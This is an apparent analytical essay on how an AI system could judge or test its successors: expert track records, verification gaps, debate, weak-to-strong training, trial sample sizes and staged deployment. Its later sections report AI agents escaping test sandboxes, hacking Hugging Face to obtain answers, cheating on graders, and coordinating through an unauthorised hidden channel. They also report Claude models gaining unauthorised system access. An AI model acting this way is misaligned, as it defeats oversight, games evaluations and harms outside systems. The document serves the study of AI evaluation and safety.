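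Knowing the experts' interests and biases can help a judge choose between them if only one has something to gain. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But if a parent's training process rewarded both candidates for winning approval, both may have learned to say what the judge likes, and comparing their interests won't help the judge choose between them.

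Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A question can be too hard for a novice at one time and easy at another. In his example, only an astronomer could say in 2000 whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it is working again. There are so many ways to get a repair wrong that repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

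A parent can build such a track record for a successor wherever results eventually become obvious. Goldman adds that experts with good track records can vouch for others or train them, so a parent might extend its trust from one successor to the next. Each extension assumes that the expertise carries over to the new successor, which has no track record of its own.

### Judging better than producing

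A novice can often recognise good work that she could not have done. For language models, researchers call the corresponding difference the *generation-verification gap*. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it using a generator $f$, which answers questions, and a verifier $g$, which scores the answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the generator's answers. A rule $w$ turns the verifier's scores $\hat u_g$ into weights, for example by keeping answers above a threshold and discarding the rest. The gap is the improvement that results:

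$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 50 times. The verifier keeps 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from 50% to about 67%, a gap of about 17 percentage points. If the verifier had kept the same fraction of the right answers as of the wrong ones, the gap would have been zero, no matter how many answers it rejected. When $f$ is the successor and $g$ is the parent, the gap measures how much the parent's judgement can improve on the successor's raw output.

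Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models current in 2024. On trivia questions, models that scored their own answers gained less than one point. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything. Qwen-2 72B got 8.8 percent of its attempts right, and using its own judgments to choose among them added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. A short program could check a completed puzzle instantly, but an easy check helps only a judge that can carry it out.

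They also had models judge one another. The gap was larger with a more capable verifier and smaller with a more capable generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a weaker model judged a stronger one. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in large and small models. One possible reason is that the models discarded rare correct answers they failed to recognise.

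Newer measurements revise the finding about facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

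The same gap appeared in GPT-5.4 on basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88 percent of the time. If it judges a correct and an incorrect score separately, it will accept only the correct one in about 70 percent of cases, only the incorrect one in 2.4 percent, and both or neither in the rest. When it accepts only one, that score is correct about 97 percent of the time, compared with half the time when it has to produce the score itself.

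The two studies differ partly in method. Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers to trivia questions, so a model that never produced the right answer had no right answer to recognise. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer, which is closer to the position of a parent judging answers its successor produced. They also found that the gap between producing and recognising an answer depends on how much a model has read about the fact. A model can do neither after very little exposure and both after a great deal.

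One of their results is less encouraging for a parent. Models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Current commercial models showed a milder form of this. When asked which song held a certain chart position in a given week, they were worse at rejecting a song from a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random one from the top ten. A parent with this weakness might be unable to tell a successor that had corrected an old mistake from one that still made it.

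All these measurements needed an answer key. For work without one, Davidson and colleagues describe an *aesthetic* gap. For example, people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to match it. They cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. But nobody can score such work exactly, so it is hard to tell whether a model has recognised quality or only a style that usually accompanies it.

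### When more judges help

Like a faulty answer key, a judge that is often wrong can still rank two systems if its mistakes don't favour either of them. Suppose A does better work than B on 60 percent of tasks, and the judge picks the better piece of work 60 percent of the time. It will prefer A in

$$0.6\times 0.6 + 0.4\times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of its comparisons. After 2,500 independent comparisons, A's lead over an even split is two standard errors. But if the judge also likes B's style enough to shift 3 percent of all verdicts towards B, it will prefer A only 49 percent of the time. More comparisons will then make the parent more confident in the wrong ranking.

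*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites evidence that learned judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. If a parent preferred its own work, that preference would do the same harm as an answer key made from its own answers.

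Adding more judges reduces error if they err independently. Lu shows that if each check of an answer is right with a probability of at least two thirds, a majority of $N$ independent checks is wrong with a probability of at most $e^{-N/18}$, so 83 checks bring the probability of error below 1 percent. This result does not apply to judges that share mistakes.

Goldman used probability to explain why. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ mean that the first and second judge endorse it. The strength of their combined evidence is

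$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)} = \frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)} .$$

If each judge endorses 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, the first judge's endorsement multiplies the odds in favour of $H$ by 9. If the second judge is independent, the last fraction is also 9, and the two endorsements together multiply the odds by 81. If the second judge always copies the first, the last fraction is 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the second judge endorses only 40 percent of the claims the first endorsed, as long as that percentage is the same for true and false claims.

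AI judges tend to fall between these extremes. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock-market data. Both were more than 90 percent accurate, but their mistakes coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. If the two judges in the example shared mistakes at twice the chance rate, two endorsements would raise the odds by a factor of 41 instead of 81. The second judge would still be useful, but if all judges accept the same 2 percent of false claims, adding more judges will not catch those claims.

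### Debate

In 2018, the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two strong systems argue before a weaker judge. In this *debate*, each side tries to convince the judge that it is right and points out flaws in the other's case. They hoped the judge could understand flaws that it would never have found on its own.

The quiet pawn move in chess has far too many possible continuations for a judge to check them all, but with debate the judge could check just one. The side that claims White can win chooses White's moves, the side that denies it chooses Black's, and the judge looks at the result. If both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also reach.

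Real debaters make mistakes, so a debater may win because its claim is true or because its opponent blundered. Theorists later tried to reduce what an honest debater must be able to do. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side can win with only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more.

A second difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*. A debater presents a false argument in 100 steps and hides the mistake so well that nobody can find it. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show where the argument fails. The same three researchers addressed this in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. One system, the prover, splits its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be correct. The estimator can rate every step at 99 percent without locating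 the mistake. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is then

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\% .$$

A sound argument of the same form would also get only 37 percent, so the guarantee needs an extra assumption, roughly that a true claim has an argument that survives small doubts about its steps.

Elasky and colleagues review early experiments, which had mixed results. Debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the text too, so some of the advantage probably came from the debaters quoting useful passages. Two studies from 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found fairly small gains for weak model judges in mathematics, programming and logic. A 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate did best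 for a given difference in ability between the stronger and weaker systems, but all four did worse as that difference grew.

Elasky and colleagues then tested a simpler form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument. They scored judges on how well they classified both right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much debate changed the judge's score, in percentage points.

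| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

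Gemini 3 Flash could solve one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it considerably better at judging a model that could solve five in eight. This is some of the best evidence that a judge does not have to be as capable as the model it judges. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, and the two small changes could be due to chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, neither condition held. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 percent, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Adding rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference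 in any pairing.

A parent could use a second copy of the successor as the critic, but the copy may share the successor's blind spots, and the critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers. Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with exact answers so they could tell when the judge was right. They regard it as an untested hypothesis that debate would also help with research or writing.

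### Skill at persuasion

Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. A skilled persuader can win support for a false claim as well as a true one, so a parent that picks the more convincing of two candidates may just be picking the better persuader. Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, points out that a speaker's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial court cases. Training that rewards a system for convincing judges could create a similar demand for a convincing manner.

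However, a debate can set two equally skilled AI systems against each other. Their skills may then cancel out, giving the advantage to the side that is right. In the consultancy trials by Elasky and colleagues, hearing only the proposer made judges more inclined to agree with it, whether its answer was right or wrong.

One candidate successor may be more skilled than the other, and the parent usually can't tell in advance. If the better persuader is also the better researcher, the parent will choose correctly even if some of the arguments that convinced it were false. Goldman's novice makes a similar inference when she takes strong debating as a sign of expertise. Whether the inference is sound depends on how closely skill at persuasion correlates with skill at the work, and the parent can't learn that from the debate.

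### Weak teachers and contradictions

A parent can also use its imperfect judgement to train a successor. In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker model. Burns and colleagues showed in 2024 that the strong model can end up more accurate than its teacher. Suppose the teacher labels 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and its mistakes follow no pattern. The student can't learn to predict random mistakes, so it may learn the underlying rule and get 90 percent right. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the student can learn to repeat them.

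The method may give the parent a better successor without giving it a way to tell that the successor is better. If the parent grades the successor against the parent's own labels, the successor will still look worse than a copy of the parent. Researchers can recognise the improvement because they have the true answers, which the parent lacks.

Another approach is to train the strong model to be easier to judge. In the *prover-verifier games* of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a strong model learns to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training aims at clear reasoning and not directly at true conclusions.

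*Consistency checks* test a candidate's answers for contradictions, so they need no answer key. Suppose a candidate gives a bill a 60 percent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 55 percent chance of failing. The true chances add up to 100 percent, so the two forecasts must be off by at least 15 points in total. If a chess program gives White a 70 percent chance of winning, it should give Black the same chance after the colours and sides are swapped. The judge can find such errors without knowing anything about politics or chess strategy.

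Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance never contradicts himself in this way, but his forecasts are useless. A candidate with no contradictions may be further from the truth than one with several, so the parent can't safely rank the two by counting their contradictions.

The parent can also look for disagreement between models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the first model's answer, and the second model's output probabilities serve as a warning signal. The second model does not write anything, so this takes between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute needed for a written verdict. But if the second model is the weaker one, it may disagree because it is wrong, and it will give no useful warning of mistakes that both models make.

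### Research judged by people who had done it

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave some of the most advanced agents available the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the output. Kirgis and colleagues chose them over peer reviewers because they considered peer review overstretched and too dependent on chance.

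The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The study covered only two papers, too few to show how often agents would fail at such work.

The judges in this study were much better equipped than a novice to judge the work. They had worked on the same questions and had their own answers, so they could recognise a weak result without relying on the agent's account. They might have undervalued a good approach that differed from theirs, though nothing in the study suggests that either agent found one.

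A parent could test successors in the same way by holding back some of its own finished research and giving them the questions it answered. It could then judge their work as an expert, and since it would know the difficulties, it might even recognise an answer better than its own. If the parent had never answered a question, it would have its failed attempts to go on but no result to compare with the successor's.

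## Whether feedback from the environment comes soon enough, and at what cost

When no judge can tell which of two pieces of work is better, real-world results may eventually show it, as when a business plan makes or loses money. But a parent may need thousands of such results, may have to wait years for them, and may do harm while collecting them.

### The number of trials

The farmer needed only a few dozen plots to compare two kinds of wheat because yields varied by just 10 percent from plot to plot. Results vary far more when a system either completes a task or fails. Suppose the parent and the successor each succeed on about half of their tasks, and each attempts $n$ tasks of its own. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

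$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}} .$$

At the usual 5 percent level, the parent counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, luck would push the measured gap below the limit half the time. For the measured gap to pass 80 percent of the time, the true gap $d$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

$$d=\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{2n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{3.92}{d^2}.$$

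The table shows how many trials this requires and how long they would take if one copy of each system worked through eight-hour tasks without a break.

| True gap | Trials per system | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 33 days |
| 10 points | 392 | 131 days |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 17 months |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 9 years |

With 100 copies of each system running at once, the trials needed to detect a five-point gap take a little over five days. They still use about 12,560 hours of computing per system, and extra copies don't help if every trial uses up something scarce, such as a patient or a place in a laboratory.

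Small improvements take disproportionately many trials to confirm. Confirming one improvement of 20 points takes about 98 trials per system, whereas confirming ten improvements of two points takes about 98,000 in total. The parent can avoid most of these trials by testing several accumulated changes together, but it may then keep a harmful change along with the good ones.

The parent can also give both systems the same tasks. Tasks that both complete or both fail don't help to separate them, so the number of tasks needed depends on how often exactly one system succeeds. If two systems with scores of 50 percent succeeded independently of each other, this would happen on half of the tasks. If it happens on only a quarter, the parent needs half as many tasks, or about 785 to detect a five-point gap. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) likewise shows that a paired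 test detects a given gap more easily when the two systems agree more often.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On many tests, pairing roughly halved the number of questions needed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to 8. Averaging several attempts at each problem reduced it further, to between 2 and 4 points.

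Repeated attempts save tasks but not running time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for paired tests that separates the two:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{d^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variation from task to task in how far one system is ahead of the other, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variation in each system's results when it repeats a task, and $K$ is the number of attempts at each task. Suppose $\omega^2$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 0.10. To detect a five-point gap, the parent needs 785 tasks with one attempt each, or about 220 tasks with ten attempts each. The second plan is better if tasks are hard to write, but if each attempt takes eight hours, that plan takes about 17,600 hours per system instead of about 6,300.

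Pairing also requires a situation that the parent can reset. It can reset most software tasks, but, as Wang notes, nobody can undo a medical treatment and try again.

All these numbers are calculated as if the trials were independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the one calculated without accounting for the grouping, so a parent would need about nine times as many questions to compensate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small, in which case the parent would need roughly three to six times as many trials as it expected.

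Even a moderate number of evaluations can be unaffordable when people have to do them. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites a 2021 study which found that detecting small differences between machine translation systems requires an infeasibly large budget.

### Late results with many causes

Running more copies can't make a single trial shorter. If a developer replaces its model every two months and a business plan takes a year to succeed or fail, the result is about a model six versions old. A developer that waited a year for each result would also lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

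When the result arrives, the parent has to work out what caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. More staff, more computing power or better data could also speed up progress. A direct test would give some teams the newer system and others the older one, then compare their progress.

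Random assignment of this kind is the standard way to separate causes. Suppose a hospital starts taking a successor's advice in the same year it hires more nurses, and deaths fall from 4 to 3 percent of patients. If the hospital assigns each patient at random to the successor's advice or the parent's, both groups benefit equally from the nurses, and any difference in their death rates is due to the advice or to chance. Detecting a fall from 4 to 3 percent with the same error rates as before requires about 5,300 patients in each group.

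Nobody can run a randomized trial of a single country's court reform, because the country can adopt only one plan at a time. If three successive versions of a system manage the reform, even a clear success won't show which version was responsible.

Results that arrive too late to help choose between the models they describe can still improve the tests used to choose later ones. If the developer learns after a year which of its past models gave good business advice, it can check which early tests predicted this and rely more on those tests when it chooses the next model.

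### Substitutes for waiting

An *early indicator* is something the parent can measure soon that usually accompanies the result it cares about, such as a company's sales in the first month. Suppose the successor's advantage on the indicator and its advantage on the final result both follow a normal curve centred on zero, with correlation $r$ across possible successors. If the parent measures the indicator perfectly and picks whichever system does better on it, the probability that it picks the system with the better final result is

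$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The indicator is right two times in three when the correlation is 0.5, and about four times in five when it is 0.8. Measuring the indicator more times can't raise these rates. The correlation may also fall once a loop starts selecting systems by the indicator, because the loop will keep systems that raise first-month sales by annoying customers who would have stayed for years.

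The parent can also have both systems forecast events and score them when the events occur. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one system assigns 70 percent to events that happen 70 percent of the time and the other assigns 60 percent, the first will score better on average, but only by 0.01 per event. With the error rates used above, the parent needs about 660 independent events to detect that difference. It can collect them quickly by using events that resolve next month, but it then has to assume that a system that forecasts those events well can also predict the effects of a fifty-year plan.

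A *simulator* returns results at once and can repeat the same situation for both systems, but its mistakes can favour the worse system. In a simulated shop whose customers never mind late deliveries, a successor that saves money by delivering late will look better than its parent. The developer could measure the simulator's error by also running both systems in a real shop, but measuring it to within two points takes about as many real trials as comparing the systems directly. The simulator therefore saves trials only if its error stays about the same for later successors.

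Some evidence suggests that abilities measured in artificial tests carry over to real settings. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said this showed that models can carry out complete cyberattacks in the real world, an ability that the UK AI Security Institute and others had measured on benchmarks. This is one developer's account of one case, in which the models had reduced safeguards and a lot of computing power. It shows that the ability can carry over, but not how reliably, or whether the model that scores higher on the benchmarks would also be better at real attacks.

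A successor may also change after its trial. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that let a model keep adjusting itself during use, partly because it will meet conditions its training did not cover. Even a perfect trial measures such a model only as it was at the time.

### Whether improvement can happen in isolation

The delays and risks would matter less if a system could improve without outside contact. Yampolskiy leaves open whether it can, and the answer depends on which ability it is trying to improve. A sealed computer can score games of Go and check formal proofs, but it can't find out whether a new drug works if its designers didn't know enough to simulate the drug's effects. It can only get better at designing drugs that do well in the simulator they gave it.

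A partly sealed system could send out one proposal at a time and receive only the result. For example, it could design a material and learn from a laboratory whether the sample broke. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so finding the best of 1,000 equally plausible designs would take at least ten answers. A laboratory that ran one test a day would therefore limit how fast the system could improve. Yampolskiy suggests using outside information to regulate the speed in this way, and asks whether the process could also pause at any point. But the laboratory would have to build whatever the system proposes, and people there may not understand what it is for.

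### When the trial itself does harm

When a parent tests a successor by letting it act, the successor's actions have real effects during the test. If the parent doesn't know what the successor can do, it also doesn't know what the test could damage.

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws in an environment that was meant to be isolated. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The models got out, entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, and also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

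OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. A parent that looks for hard problems by collecting those it has failed will collect such tasks too. Some may be impossible, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

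The test score did not reflect the danger. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found them. They continued their attack to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include, and OpenAI says continuing did not raise their scores.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July the company reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had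 removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for all of these evaluations. It blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring of what models write while reasoning. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that it had resumed them by 31 August, with an automatic system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that outside testers must now monitor tests continuously, run them without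 internet access and establish whether each task is possible.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company first wanted better alignment and better protection of the model's weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also limited the internal use of one new model while it continued testing, and that it would try waiting two weeks before using a new model to help train later ones. This is close to the pause that Yampolskiy asked about, although people still control the process and decide when to stop it.

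### Smaller trials and reversible ones

A parent can test a successor in stages before full use. It can start the successor in a sealed environment, then let it propose actions that need a person's approval, then give it a small share of real work that the parent can undo. These limited trials provide most of the information that full use would. A company with a million tasks a day can detect a five-point gap by giving the successor 1,570 of them, less than 0.2 percent of one day's work. Anthropic's two-week wait is also long enough, since 38 copies could complete 1,570 eight-hour tasks in that time.

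But a trial of this size can miss rare harms. If nothing goes wrong in $n$ independent trials, the true accident rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, because a system with that rate would get through all $n$ without an accident about 5 percent of the time. After 1,570 safe trials, the rate could still be about one in 520. At that rate, a million tasks would lead to about 1,900 accidents. Some accidents are also irreversible. If a stranger reads a stolen document, restoring the company's files from a backup doesn't undo the harm.

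Small trials can also miss what many copies do together. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. A trial of one agent would not have revealed this collaboration, which OpenAI thinks may have made the agents much more capable together than any one of them alone.

Stronger safeguards change what the test measures. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that tests like OpenAI's belong in an environment completely cut off from the internet. Such a test would be safer, but it could not show how a model behaves with internet access, which its users may give it. An automatic system that ends suspicious tasks has a similar effect. If it stops 5 percent of the successor's attempts and none of the parent's, the parent could create or erase a five-point lead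 by counting those attempts as failures.

Finally, each stage relies on a barrier that the successor can't get past, and a more capable successor needs a better barrier. When OpenAI rebuilt one of its systems in early July, the rebuild happened to erase the agents' unauthorised channel, but the agents made another within days. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't know that the channel existed or how much the agents were communicating.

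According to ITPro, Anthropic now wants its outside testers to have the model itself search the test environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision. This makes use of the successor's greater ability, and the testers can confirm and fix any weakness it reports, but if it reports none, they have nothing to check.
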